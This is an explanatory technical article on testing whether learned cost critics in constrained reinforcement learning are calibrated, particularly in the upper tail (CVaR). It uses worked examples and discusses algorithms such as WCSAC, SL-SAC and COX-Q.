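# Testing the calibration of learned cost estimates in constrained reinforcement learning

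## Constrained reinforcement learning, cost quantiles and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, a safety cost, and looks for the highest reward among policies whose cost stays under a set limit. A delivery robot might earn reward for speed and incur a cost for each collision. Many methods rely on a cost critic, a neural network that predicts future cost, and how strongly training pushes the policy toward safe behavior depends on that prediction. Testing the critic's calibration means comparing its predictions with the costs that actually occur.

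In this invented example, a critic wrongly predicts that a policy will meet its cost limit. The limit requires the worst 5% of episodes, or runs of the policy, to have an average cost of no more than 30. From one start state, the critic predicts that 95% of episodes will cost 24 or less and that the rest will average 30, exactly the limit. An engineer then runs the same policy from that state for 1,000 episodes that were not used to train the critic. The prediction implies that about 50 episodes will cost more than 24, but 74 do, and those 74 average 33. The predicted distribution puts 18 episodes above 30, but there are 32. The worst 50 episodes average 36.7, more than a fifth over the limit.

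### The constrained problem and its multiplier

The usual formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, which most of the field, including *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021), takes from Eitan Altman's work of the 1990s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward and a safety cost for each step, and a limit d. The episode cost is the sum of the safety costs in one run. In the basic version, the policy must maximise expected total reward while keeping its expected episode cost at or below d. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* also lets the limit apply to other features of the cost distribution, such as its variance or the average of its worst cases.

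Most papers also discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. A critic trained that way predicts a discounted sum, so a fair test has to discount the observed costs the same way. The invented case has no discount.

A common approach turns the constraint into a penalty. The algorithm trains the policy on reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the multiplier, and adjusts λ as training proceeds:

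λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

Here C is the current estimate of the quantity being limited, and η is a small step size. λ rises when C is above the limit and falls when C is below it, but never goes below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. Suppose λ is 0.50 and η is 0.01. Using the 36.7 from the fresh episodes as C raises λ to 0.567, while using the critic's 30 leaves it unchanged.

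In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) pointed out that the rule adds up past excesses, as an integral controller does, so the cost tends to oscillate around the limit and the multiplier oscillates with it. They damped these oscillations by adding terms for the current excess and its rate of change.

Algorithms differ in where C comes from. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) takes it from the costs of previous episodes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses a learned cost distribution to check whether the constraint holds, and the result guides the multiplier that weights safety. Errors in the WCSAC critic therefore directly affect the multiplier.

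### Why the upper tail matters

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small maze that shows the problem with limiting only the mean cost. A short path to the goal has a low average cost, but with a small probability a guard appears and the cost goes far beyond the limit. A longer path has a fixed cost within the limit. If, to take invented numbers, the short path costs 10 in 90% of episodes and 110 in the other 10%, and the long path always costs 25, the mean costs are 20 and 25. Both paths then satisfy a mean limit of 30. Even with a critic that predicts means perfectly, the short path looks safer, although one in ten of its episodes costs more than three times the limit.

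If costs are never negative and the mean is 30, the worst 5% of episodes can average as much as 600, because they contribute only 0.05 times their own average to the overall mean. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026) derive this bound (the limit on the mean divided by the tail share, plus an allowance for the critic's error) to argue for constraining the tail directly.

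Two quantities describe that tail. The quantile at level τ is the smallest cost z for which the probability of a cost no larger than z is at least τ. The 95% quantile thus has level 0.95, and its tail share, the fraction of outcomes beyond it, is 0.05. An outcome above the quantile predicted for it is an exceedance. CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, is the mean cost in the worst tail share of outcomes; finance calls it expected shortfall. It equals the average of all the quantiles in the tail:

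CVaR = (1/0.05) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0.95 to 1

where q(u) is the quantile at level u. The invented critic predicts an exponential tail, for which q(u) = 24 + 6 ln(0.05/(1 − u)). That gives 24 at the 95% level and 33.7 at the 99% level, and the average over the whole tail is 30. The quantile records where the tail starts and is blind to how far it reaches. If every cost above 24 doubled, the 95% quantile would still be 24, while CVaR would go from 30 to 60.

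CVaR notation is easy to misread. McCarthy and colleagues use α for the tail share in one formula and for the level in another, and Zhang and Weng define CVaR on rewards, so the bad tail is the lower one. Entering the tail share, 0.05, in code that takes the level, 0.95, gives the mean of the top 95% of costs, which is usually close to the ordinary mean.

### How a critic learns quantiles

A distributional critic predicts many quantiles of future cost, where an ordinary critic predicts one mean. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, build the method up from the quantile loss. For a prediction v and an observed outcome z, the loss at level τ is

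τ(z − v) if z ≥ v, and (1 − τ)(v − z) if z < v.

At level 0.95, a unit of underprediction adds nineteen times as much loss as a unit of overprediction. If v rises slightly, each outcome above v contributes τ less loss per unit of increase, and each outcome below it contributes 1 − τ more. If F(v) is the probability of an outcome up to v, the expected loss changes at the rate (1 − τ)F(v) − τ(1 − F(v)) = F(v) − τ. The expected loss stops falling where F(v) = τ, so the best v is the τ-quantile.

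In the invented case, 74 of the 1,000 episodes have costs above the estimate v = 24. They pull the estimate up with a total weight of 74 × 0.95 = 70.3, and the other 926 pull it down with a total weight of 926 × 0.05 = 46.3, so training on these episodes would raise the estimate. If 50 episodes had costs above the estimate, the two weights would balance at 47.5.

As a learning rule, this moves the 95% quantile up by 0.95 of a step whenever an outcome lands on or above it and down by 0.05 of a step otherwise. The size of the miss plays no part: costs of 25 and 250 move an estimate of 24 by the same amount. Only the higher quantiles, each with its own estimate, can register that the second cost was ten times the first. (Keswani and colleagues, like many who train deep critics, use a version of the loss that is quadratic for small errors, which can shift the minimiser off the exact quantile.)

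The rule described so far needs the total cost of a finished episode, but temporal-difference learning does not. After a single step, the algorithm forms targets by adding that step's cost to the discounted quantiles that the critic predicts for the next state. It then calculates the share of targets below the current estimate. If that share is smaller than τ, the estimate goes up, and if it is larger, the estimate goes down. As Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, the advantage is that learning can proceed from short transitions without waiting for the episode to end.

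The drawback is that only one step's cost in each target is observed, and the rest is the critic's own forecast. Convergence makes these forecasts consistent from one step to the next, but does not guarantee that they match the costs of whole episodes. Rowland and colleagues give a two-state reward example in which a two-quantile predictor puts half its probability on a return of 20, although the true return is always lower. Cheng and colleagues add that updates pull extreme quantiles more weakly toward their targets. The guaranteed pull in their analysis scales with τ(1 − τ), which is 0.25 at the median and 0.0475 at level 0.95, although the noise in the updates shrinks as well. Their theorem covers reward in small, finite problems, so how much of it carries over to a deep cost critic is an open question.

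Keswani and colleagues use a critic network that takes the quantile level as an input, so it can predict the quantile at any level between 0 and 1. They estimate CVaR by drawing levels at random from the tail and averaging the predicted quantiles at those levels.

### Calibration over all cases, within groups and given the prediction

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx and Kuleshov, 2024) uses two functions to specify what should agree and when. A "witness function" picks the quantity whose predicted and observed averages should match, and a "context function" picks the cases in which they should match. In the invented example, the witness can be whether the cost exceeds 24 and the context can be all the episodes. The predicted average is then 0.05 and the observed average is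 0.074.

The weakest useful requirement takes all cases together. Torres, Nott and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Local Recalibration of Neural Networks*, state it for quantiles: over a long run of predictions, the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile should equal its level, for every level. The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks all levels at once. It is the predicted probability of a cost no larger than the one observed. For an episode that cost 30, the invented critic gives

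PIT = 1 − 0.05 × e^(−(30 − 24)/6) = 1 − 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.982.

If the critic is calibrated, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of them fall above 0.95 and 1.8% above 0.982. In the 1,000 episodes, 7.4% fall above 0.95 and 3.2% above 0.982.

Safety costs are often counts, such as the number of collisions. The predicted distribution then has jumps, so the PIT values are not evenly spread even when the predictions are calibrated. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard fix, which is to draw the PIT at random between the predicted probability of a cost below the observed one and the predicted probability of a cost at or below it.

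Predictions can match outcomes over all cases but not within groups of cases. Torres and colleagues studied neural networks that predict a single number, outside reinforcement learning. They found that after recalibration, 95% prediction intervals had the intended coverage overall, but lost it when cases were selected by their inputs or by features of the prediction. Calibration within groups requires agreement inside each stated group, such as each start state or each type of action. A third version groups cases by their predicted distribution and requires the outcomes in each group to follow that distribution. Allen and colleagues use the established name for this, auto-calibration.

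The "unfocused forecaster", which Allen and colleagues take from earlier work by Gneiting and others, shows that the first version differs from the third. The outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1, and μ is drawn from a standard normal distribution for each case. The forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin and predicts an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy shifted up by 1 on heads or down by 1 on tails. Every forecast is therefore wrong, but the PIT values are exactly uniform.

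The up-shifted forecast has the same shape as the down-shifted one but sits exactly 1 higher. So if the forecast on heads has its quantile at μ + a, the forecast on tails has it at μ + a − 1. Averaged over the toss, the chance of an outcome below the quantile is ½[Φ(a) + Φ(a − 1)], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is also the probability that the heads forecast assigns to outcomes below μ + a, which is the quantile's level by definition.

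At level 0.95, a is about 2.34. Outcomes exceed the predicted quantile about 1% of the time on heads and 9% on tails, so the overall rate is exactly 5%. An observer who can't see the coin can still detect part of the fault by grouping cases by forecast. The toss is more likely to have raised a forecast centred on 2 than lowered it, and the exceedance rate among such forecasts is about 2%. Among forecasts centred on −2, it is about 8%. This pattern is worse for a cost critic than the reverse would be, because a policy seeks out cases with low predicted cost, where outcomes exceed the predicted quantile more often.

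Errors cannot cancel like this in the invented case, because there is only one prediction for the single start state, so the first and third versions of calibration are equivalent. The two versions can differ when a critic makes predictions for many states and actions.

### Calibrated, accurate, informative

A critic can be informative but badly calibrated. For example, a critic that predicts exactly half of every cost still ranks all actions correctly by cost, but a constraint check based on its predictions would accept policies whose true cost is twice the limit.

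A good accuracy score does not guarantee that the tail is right either. Proper scoring rules penalise each probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. They are useful for ranking critics, but Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no such rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail behaviour. A theorem by Keswani and colleagues bounds the error in CVaR by the root-mean-square error of the quantiles over all levels, divided by the square root of the tail share. With a tail share of 0.05 the divisor is 0.22, so a root-mean-square error of only 1.5 allows the CVaR error of 6.7 in the invented case.

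A critic can also fail in the opposite way, by being calibrated but useless. If the policy in the maze takes each path half the time, a critic could predict the same pooled distribution for both paths, with a cost of 10 with probability 0.45, 25 with probability 0.5 and 110 with probability 0.05. This is exactly right over all episodes. It is also right conditional on the prediction, because the critic makes the same prediction every time. But it gives both paths a CVaR of 110 at tail share 0.05, although the long path never costs more than 25, so training on it gives the policy no safety incentive to favour either path. Gneiting and others, whom Torres and colleagues follow, therefore ask for forecasts that are as sharp, or narrow, as possible subject to being calibrated. Sorting the episodes by path reveals the critic's error, because the cost is 110 in 10% of runs on the short path and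 in none on the long one, while the critic predicts 5% for both.

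## How a cost estimate sets the penalty and how it comes to be wrong

An algorithm can use a cost critic's prediction in the policy update, to compare actions, and in the multiplier update, to check the policy against the limit. Algorithms differ in where they use it, so the same error can be harmless in one and dangerous in another.

### Where the prediction enters

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) uses the prediction in both places. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, train the policy to lower the following loss, averaged over states from the replay buffer (a store of past steps) and over actions from the current policy:

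w log π(a | s) − Q(s, a) + λ × CVaR(s, a)

Here Q is the predicted reward, λ is the multiplier, and CVaR(s, a) is the critic's prediction for the cost that follows action a in state s. The first term, with weight w, keeps the policy somewhat random. The multiplier update compares the limit with the average predicted CVaR over such states and actions. Observed costs affect the multiplier only through the critic's training.

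In the worked case, this makes the multiplier λ stop rising too early. It stays at 0.50, whereas ten updates with the observed CVaR of 36.7 would have raised it to 1.17. Longer training doesn't help as long as the critic keeps its error, because the predicted CVaR doesn't exceed the limit. The opposite error reduces reward instead of safety. If the critic predicted 36.7 when the true CVaR was 30, λ would keep rising and make the policy more cautious than the limit requires.

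Yang and colleagues saw something similar in two simulated robot tasks, PointGoal and CarButton. They set a limit of 25 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes (a tail share of 0.5). With a critic that models cost as a Gaussian, the multiplier quickly settled at a small value, but over 1,000 evaluation episodes the worst half averaged 38.29 in PointGoal and 62.97 in CarButton. In their interpretation, the algorithm apparently treated an unsafe policy as safe. With a quantile critic, the same averages were 22.60 and 20.13.

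The Gaussian shape can't be the whole explanation. The mean costs were 37.23 and 58.51, already above the limit, and the CVaR of a Gaussian is never below its mean, so a critic with the right mean would have kept the multiplier rising whatever shape it assumed. The predicted mean was probably too low as well, though the paper doesn't compare the critic's predictions with the observed costs.

Even with a perfect critic, the estimate used to update WCSAC's multiplier would differ from the cost of a whole episode, partly because the critic predicts discounted cost. Yang and colleagues convert the cost limit to the same scale by assuming that every step costs the same. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. They concede that the assumption isn't strictly correct, since episodes often begin with no cost. If an episode's whole cost of 25 fell at step 500, its discounted value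 at the start would be only 0.16.

Averaging CVaRs across start states creates the other gap. Suppose episodes start equally often in a state that always leads to a cost of 10 and in one that always leads to a cost of 50. The average of the two CVaRs is 30, but the worst 5% of all episodes each cost 50. The worked case avoids this problem only because it has a single start state.

### What realised costs protect against

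Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), the algorithm of Keswani and colleagues, keeps the critic's CVaR in the policy loss but updates the multiplier from a sliding window of recent episode costs. It averages the ⌈εN⌉ largest costs in the window, where N is the number of episodes and ε is the tail share, and compares that average with the limit. Keswani and colleagues chose this design because WCSAC's penalty stays too weak if its critic underestimates the tail early in training.

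In the worked case, a window that resembled the fresh episodes would give 36.7 instead of 30, and the multiplier would rise. Some errors in the critic are then harmless. If the critic is 6.7 too low for every action, the differences between actions are still right, and the policy update uses only those differences. If every prediction is half the true value, a multiplier twice as large restores the correct penalty, and the realised costs will raise it to that size.

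When errors differ between actions, raising the multiplier can push the policy toward the worse action. In the maze from the previous section, the short path occasionally costs 110 and the long path always costs 25. Suppose the critic misses the rare high cost and predicts a CVaR of 20 for the short path and 25 for the long one. The policy takes the short path, the realised CVaR is 110, and the multiplier λ rises. But the penalty on the long path exceeds the penalty on the short one by 5λ, so each increase in λ pushes the policy harder toward the dangerous short path.

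The window also has weaknesses. With 50 episodes and a tail share of 0.05, the estimate is calculated from three costs, some of which may come from earlier versions of the policy. Keswani and colleagues ran their main experiments with a tail share of 0.5, which uses half the window. They also tested MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with a limit of 0.1, and the cost stayed above the limit for SL-SAC and every method they compared it with. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic, which may be right, but a critic that ranks actions wrongly would produce the same result.

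*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm that uses the critic's cost predictions in both the policy update and the multiplier update, as WCSAC does. The basic version uses predicted means, and the navigation experiments use an upper bound based on CVaR. COX-Q also uses the predicted mean to limit exploration, shortening an exploratory step if the full step would take the predicted cost over the limit. Li and colleagues note that this method assumes accurate cost estimates and that, without them, it doesn't effectively control the cost incurred during data collection.

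A test therefore has to target the quantity that the penalty uses. For WCSAC, it has to check the level of the predicted CVaR, with the same discount and averaging as in the multiplier update, and also the differences between actions. For SL-SAC, the differences between actions matter most. Showing that the critic predicts mean costs well is not enough for either method.

### The SL-SAC error bound

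The bound on CVaR error by Keswani and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, follows from a short calculation. For a given state and action, let e(u) be the gap between the true and the predicted quantile at level u, and let δ be the root-mean-square of e(u) over all levels from 0 to 1. CVaR is the average quantile in the tail, so the error in CVaR is the average of e(u) there. With every integral running from 1 − ε to 1,

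|CVaR error| = (1/ε) |∫ e(u) du|
≤ (1/ε) ∫ |e(u)| du
≤ (1/ε) × √ε × √(∫ e(u)² du)
≤ δ/√ε

The third line applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last line replaces the squared error in the tail with the squared error over all levels, which is at least as large.

At tail share 0.05, a root-mean-square error of δ = 2 allows a CVaR error of up to 2/0.224 = 8.9. A critic reaches this maximum if it predicts every quantile below the 95% level exactly and is 8.9 too low at every level above it. A critic that is 2 too low at every level has the same δ, but its CVaR error is only 2. Knowing δ is therefore not enough to tell whether a critic is good enough, or whether it overestimates CVaR, which is the safer error.

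In practice nobody knows δ, because calculating it requires the true quantiles, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. Their theory suggests lowering the limit by δ/√ε as a safety margin, which would mean enforcing 21.1 instead of 30 in the worked case with δ = 2. They left the limit unchanged, partly because the bound describes the worst case and partly because they considered the error small.

The critic's training loss fell quickly to a low value in several environments, and they conclude from this that its error is small and that it "closely tracks" the true distribution. But the targets in this loss depend largely on the critic's own predictions, so the loss can be low even when the critic is wrong.

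The loss also depends on how large the costs are. With the plain quantile loss at level 0.95, even a perfect critic has an expected loss of 0.05 × (CVaR − mean). If all of a policy's costs halve, this minimum halves too, so a falling loss may only show that costs are falling. In two of the ten benchmark tasks, SL-SAC's final policies had an average cost of 0.00. A critic that always predicted zero would have a loss of about zero on those tasks.

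The benchmark results don't show whether the critic's CVaR was right either. SL-SAC had the lowest mean cost in seven of the ten tasks, based on 30 evaluation runs for each of five training runs, but this is evidence about the policies, not the critic's estimates. Testing those estimates would require comparing the critic's CVaR with the CVaR of observed costs, which the paper doesn't do.

Another theorem by Keswani and colleagues bounds how often costs exceed the limit. In upper-tail terms, if the tail is exponential and the true CVaR is within the limit, at most ε/e of episodes exceed the limit, where ε is the tail share and e is about 2.718. For a tail share of 0.05, the bound is 1.8%, or 18 episodes in 1,000, which is also the number the critic predicts in the worked case. The observed number was 32. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the true CVaR to be within the limit,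 because in the worked case only the critic's predicted CVaR is.

### Selecting actions with noisy estimates

Even if a critic's errors average zero, its estimates will be too low on average for the actions a policy chooses because of their low predicted cost, and underestimating cost is the unsafe direction. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 30, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, independently of the other. The lower estimate is 26 three times out of four and 34 otherwise, so it averages 28. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages almost exactly 26.

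Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that underestimating costs is a main reason why constrained algorithms break their limits during training. When a policy is over the limit, the update moves it toward actions with a low predicted cost. Temporal-difference learning then uses those low predictions as targets for earlier states, which spreads the error to them. Reinforcement learning has long had the opposite problem with rewards, where selecting the highest estimate leads to overestimation. The bias is worse for a safety cost because it makes dangerous actions look acceptable.

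They also measured the bias by comparing the critic's prediction for various states during training with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They did this for two established algorithms, the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which solves for each policy update under the cost constraint. In both, the critic consistently and significantly underestimated the cost across various environments. They plotted the size of the bias over training but gave no number for it in the text.

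This is rare direct evidence about cost critics, but these critics predicted mean costs, not quantiles, so it doesn't show how far off their upper quantiles would have been. Selecting the lowest estimate would probably cause more error in the tail, because few outcomes inform an upper quantile and its estimate is noisier. The measurement also doesn't show why the critics underestimated costs. A critic that starts with estimates near zero and learns slowly will underestimate costs while they are high, even if nothing selects the lowest estimate.

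In a further experiment on two navigation tasks, PointGoal and CarGoal, Gao and colleagues trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction. This reduced the underestimation but did not remove it, which they attribute to the two networks making similar errors. (Their own remedy, MICE, adds an artificial cost near states that the policy has found unsafe.)

Li and colleagues compared critics' estimates with recorded evaluation episodes in five navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and ten training runs per method. The critics underestimated cost early in training, while the policies were exceeding the limit. Li and colleagues attribute this to sparse costs, since most steps have zero cost and the critic therefore has few nonzero examples to learn from. Later in training, the bias of COX-Q approached zero, while the other methods were either too conservative or unstable. The sign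 of the error can therefore change during training, and a critic that passes a calibration test late in training may have failed badly early on.

### Old data

The replay buffer is another source of error because its states are those that earlier policies visited. A stored step is still a valid record of what happened after an action, and the algorithm can pair it with a next action from the current policy. But the critic learns most about the states where old policies spent their time, and it may have little data on the states the current policy visits. In the experiments of Keswani and colleagues, the buffer holds a million steps, so a run of that length keeps every step, including those from the untrained policy at the start.

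The sign of this error depends on how earlier policies behaved. WCSAC averages its predicted CVaR over the buffer, so if early policies often visited dangerous states, those states raise the average and the multiplier becomes too high. If early policies hardly moved and incurred no cost, the average is too low. Yang and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that with strong discounting or very long episodes, every visited state can count as a start state, and that the mismatch shrinks during training. They add that it works well in practice even when these conditions don't hold. However, including old states in a test of the critic can hide an error that affects only the current policy.

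### A Gaussian in place of a skewed distribution

A Gaussian critic learns only a mean and a variance, and calculates CVaR from them by a formula. At tail share 0.05, CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. If the true cost is exponential with mean 10, its standard deviation is also 10, and the Gaussian gives a 95% quantile of 26.4 and a CVaR of 30.6. The true values are 30.0 and 40.0, so the critic underestimates CVaR by more than 9 even when its mean and variance are exactly right. *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same failure with a sketch of a skewed distribution.

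With a larger tail share, the Gaussian formula can overestimate the tail cost instead of underestimating it. At a tail share of 0.5, it adds 0.80 standard deviations to the mean. For the exponential cost, that gives 18.0, slightly above the true value of 16.9. The tail share was also 0.5 in PointGoal and CarButton, which is another reason to doubt that the Gaussian shape alone explains the failures there.

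A toy problem by Yang and colleagues better isolates the effect of the cost distribution's shape. A spy goes on a series of missions, each with a random reward and a random cost. In the first version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian. In the second, spies who gather too little information in the first five missions retire early, so the distribution of total cost has two peaks. At a tail share of 0.1, the policy trained with the Gaussian critic stayed within the cost limit in the first version but exceeded it in the second. The policy trained with the quantile critic stayed within the limit in both. In the two-peaked version, policies trained with the Gaussian critic were safe at tail shares of 0.7 and above, and became increasingly unsafe as the tail share fell.

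### Too few quantiles in the tail

A quantile critic doesn't assume a shape for the cost distribution, but it may have very few quantiles in the tail. Many such critics, including the one used by Li and colleagues, predict M quantiles at the fixed midpoint levels (m − 0.5)/M, for m from 1 to M. With M = 25, the levels are 0.02, 0.06 and so on up to 0.94 and 0.98. Only 0.98 lies above 0.95, so the CVaR at tail share 0.05 has to be estimated from a single quantile.

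This does little harm when the tail is exponential, as the critic predicts in the worked case. The quantile at level 0.98 is then 24 + 6 ln(0.05/0.02) = 29.5, close to the CVaR of 30. But if the tail is heavier, with the quantile at level u equal to 24 × √(0.05/(1 − u)), the 95% quantile is still 24 and CVaR rises to 48, while the quantile at level 0.98 is only 37.9. The grid does not capture the much larger costs in the last 2% of the distribution.

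More quantiles don't always improve the CVaR estimate. With M = 32, two levels lie above 0.95, at about 0.953 and 0.984. In the exponential case, their quantiles are 24.4 and 31.0, which average 27.7, a worse estimate than the single quantile of the smaller grid. The two levels represent the top 6.25% of outcomes instead of the top 5%, so the average includes costs from below the tail.

Some algorithms also change the grid on purpose. In its velocity tasks, COX-Q pools the quantiles from several critics and discards the lowest, which raises the cost estimate. A calibration test would show that these predictions are too high, as intended.

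SL-SAC and the quantile version of WCSAC draw quantile levels at random instead of using a fixed grid, but both used only 32 at a time. In training, where the levels are drawn between 0 and 1, none of the 32 is above 0.95 about 19% of the time. To estimate CVaR, SL-SAC draws its 32 levels from the tail alone. With the exponential tail of the worked case, the average of 32 such draws has a standard error of about 1.1, so repeated estimates from the same critic would vary by about that much around 30. A test should use many more draws to avoid confusing this noise with the critic's own error.

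### The Huber version of the quantile loss

Both algorithms train the critic with the partly quadratic quantile loss from the previous section, known as the Huber version. For errors smaller than a threshold κ, the size of a miss counts as well as its direction. If all errors fall within κ, the critic no longer learns a quantile at all. It learns an expectile, the value v at which

τ × (average amount by which outcomes exceed v) = (1 − τ) × (average amount by which they fall short of v)

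where both averages run over all outcomes and count zero for those on the other side. For a standard normal distribution at level 0.95, the quantile is 1.645 and the expectile is about 1.14. A critic that predicted 1.14 as its 95% quantile would see exceedances in 12.7% of episodes instead of 5%.

How close the critic comes to this extreme depends on κ relative to the spread of the costs. Both Yang and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues set κ = 1. For a standard normal cost, the prediction that minimizes the Huber loss is then about 1.31, and 9.5% of costs exceed it. In the worked case, where costs run to tens of units, the same κ would lower a correct 95% quantile only from 24 to about 23.6, assuming the exponential shape continues just below 24.

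Discounting makes the problem worse, because it shrinks the costs while κ stays the same. Under the conversion in WCSAC, an episode cost of 25 may become a discounted cost of about 2.5, and κ = 1 is large on that scale. Yang and colleagues warn that the Huber loss may bias the cost distribution, especially for large κ, and leave the size of the effect to future work. For normal and exponential costs, the bias lowers the estimated upper quantiles, which tends to understate risk.

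### When the critic learns from its own quantiles

A quantile critic can also converge to the wrong distribution even with unlimited data and no error in fitting its targets, because it keeps only a fixed set of quantiles and loses whatever lies between or beyond them at each step. Keswani and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated distributional updates converge to the true cost distribution, but it concerns exact updates, which carry the whole distribution from one step to the next.

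In an invented example, an episode has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of a collision with a cost of 100, and costs are not discounted. A critic predicts 25 quantiles at midpoint levels, so its highest level is 0.98. At the last step, the cost is zero with probability 0.99, so all 25 quantiles are correctly zero. One step earlier, the learning target is the cost of the current step plus the quantiles predicted for the next one, which are all zero. The target is therefore also zero with probability 0.99, and so are all the quantiles at this step.

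The same thing happens at every step back to the start, so the critic predicts a cost of zero at every level and a CVaR of zero. But 39% of episodes contain at least one collision, and the worst 5% of episodes cost about 231 on average. More training data would not change the predictions, which are perfectly consistent from one step to the next. An ordinary critic that predicts only the mean would learn the correct value of 50.

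A critic that draws its levels at random can avoid this problem, because some of the levels it trains on lie above 0.99. Its accuracy then depends on how well the network fits those rare levels. A cost critic can also overstate the risk, as it would with the kind of error in the previous section's two-quantile example by Rowland, Munos and colleagues.

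## Collecting outcomes to test the estimate against

A critic's predictions can be consistent from one step to the next and still be wrong, as the collision example shows, so a test has to compare them with observed costs. The engineer first freezes the policy, the critic, and everything else that affects a prediction, including the running averages that many implementations use to rescale observations. Many algorithms also keep several copies of the critic, in which case the engineer tests the copy, or combination of copies, that sets the penalty.

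The engineer next chooses the quantity to test, its level and the smallest error that matters. In the worked case, these could be the CVaR of the episode cost from the start state, level 0.95 and an error of 3, a tenth of the limit. The smallest error determines how many episodes the test needs, which the next section calculates. The engineer should make all three choices before seeing any costs, because someone who tries several levels will probably find one at which the critic passes.

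Then the engineer runs fresh episodes and stores each prediction before the outcome is known, along with the state, the action and the version of the critic. Every episode that starts has to count. If the simulator sometimes crashes during a violent collision, discarding the crashed runs removes costs from the very tail under test. The test episodes must also stay out of the replay buffer and out of any choice between critics. An engineer who picks the best of ten critics on 1,000 episodes needs new episodes to test the winner. (Repeated tests during training raise a similar problem, which a later section covers.)

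### Matching the outcome to the prediction

If the critic predicts discounted cost, the observed costs need the same discount, applied step by step. The shortcut from the previous section assumes equal costs at every step, so a limit of 25 becomes

(25/1,000) × (1 − 0.99^1000)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 2.5

This shortcut doesn't work for observed episodes, because the timing of their costs matters. A cost of 50 at step 400 has a discounted value of 0.9, while a cost of 5 at step 20 has a discounted value of 4.1. The worst 5% of episodes by discounted cost may therefore not be the worst 5% by total cost, and no single factor converts the CVaR of discounted cost into the CVaR of total cost. Showing that a critic predicts discounted cost doesn't establish that the policy meets a limit on total cost, but the same episodes can be used to check that. Gao and colleagues avoided this mismatch by setting the limit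 on discounted cost.

Time limits cause a similar mismatch. Some training code treats a time limit as an interruption and has the critic predict costs beyond it, so a sum of observed costs that stops at the limit is too small. With a steady cost and γ = 0.99, the sum from a state 100 steps before the limit omits 37% of the future discounted cost, and a state needs at least 459 steps left for the sum to omit less than 1%. The engineer can let test episodes run past the limit or test only states far enough from it. Using the critic's own prediction for the missing costs would test the critic partly against itself.

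Other code treats the time limit as a real end, after which there are no more costs. The critic then needs the remaining time as an input. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that the same state can have different future returns with one step left than with three. Without the remaining time, the critic predicts a blend of the two, which will be wrong for both even if it is right on average.

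The test episodes should also choose actions the way the critic's training targets do. Many critics predict the cost of a policy that samples its actions, but evaluation code often takes the policy's average or most likely action, and data collection may add exploration noise. These choices can produce different costs, so a deterministic version of the policy needs its own episodes.

Partway through an episode, the critic predicts only the remaining cost, so its prediction should be tested against the sum of the remaining costs, discounted from that step. *Safety Modulation* (2025) estimates the cost of an entire episode by adding the undiscounted costs so far to the critic's discounted prediction. Suppose each step costs 0.025 and the whole episode costs 25. Halfway through, the costs so far come to 12.5 and a perfect critic predicts 2.5, so the estimate is 15 rather than 25. Without discounting,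 adding the two gives a valid estimate of the total. This also works for quantiles, because adding a known past cost shifts the whole distribution by that amount.

### Why the critic's later predictions can't replace the outcome

Waiting for an episode to end is slow, so it is tempting to compare each prediction with the next cost plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. The average gap between the two is the Bellman error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well it indicates the true error of predictors of mean reward. If Δ is the error of a prediction, then

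Bellman error = Δ(now) − γ × average Δ(next)

Errors with the same sign therefore largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. A critic whose errors are +1 or −1 at random also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although its errors are a hundred times smaller. A cost critic that predicted every mean 6.7 too low would have a Bellman error of magnitude 0.067, which is easy to overlook among noisy costs.

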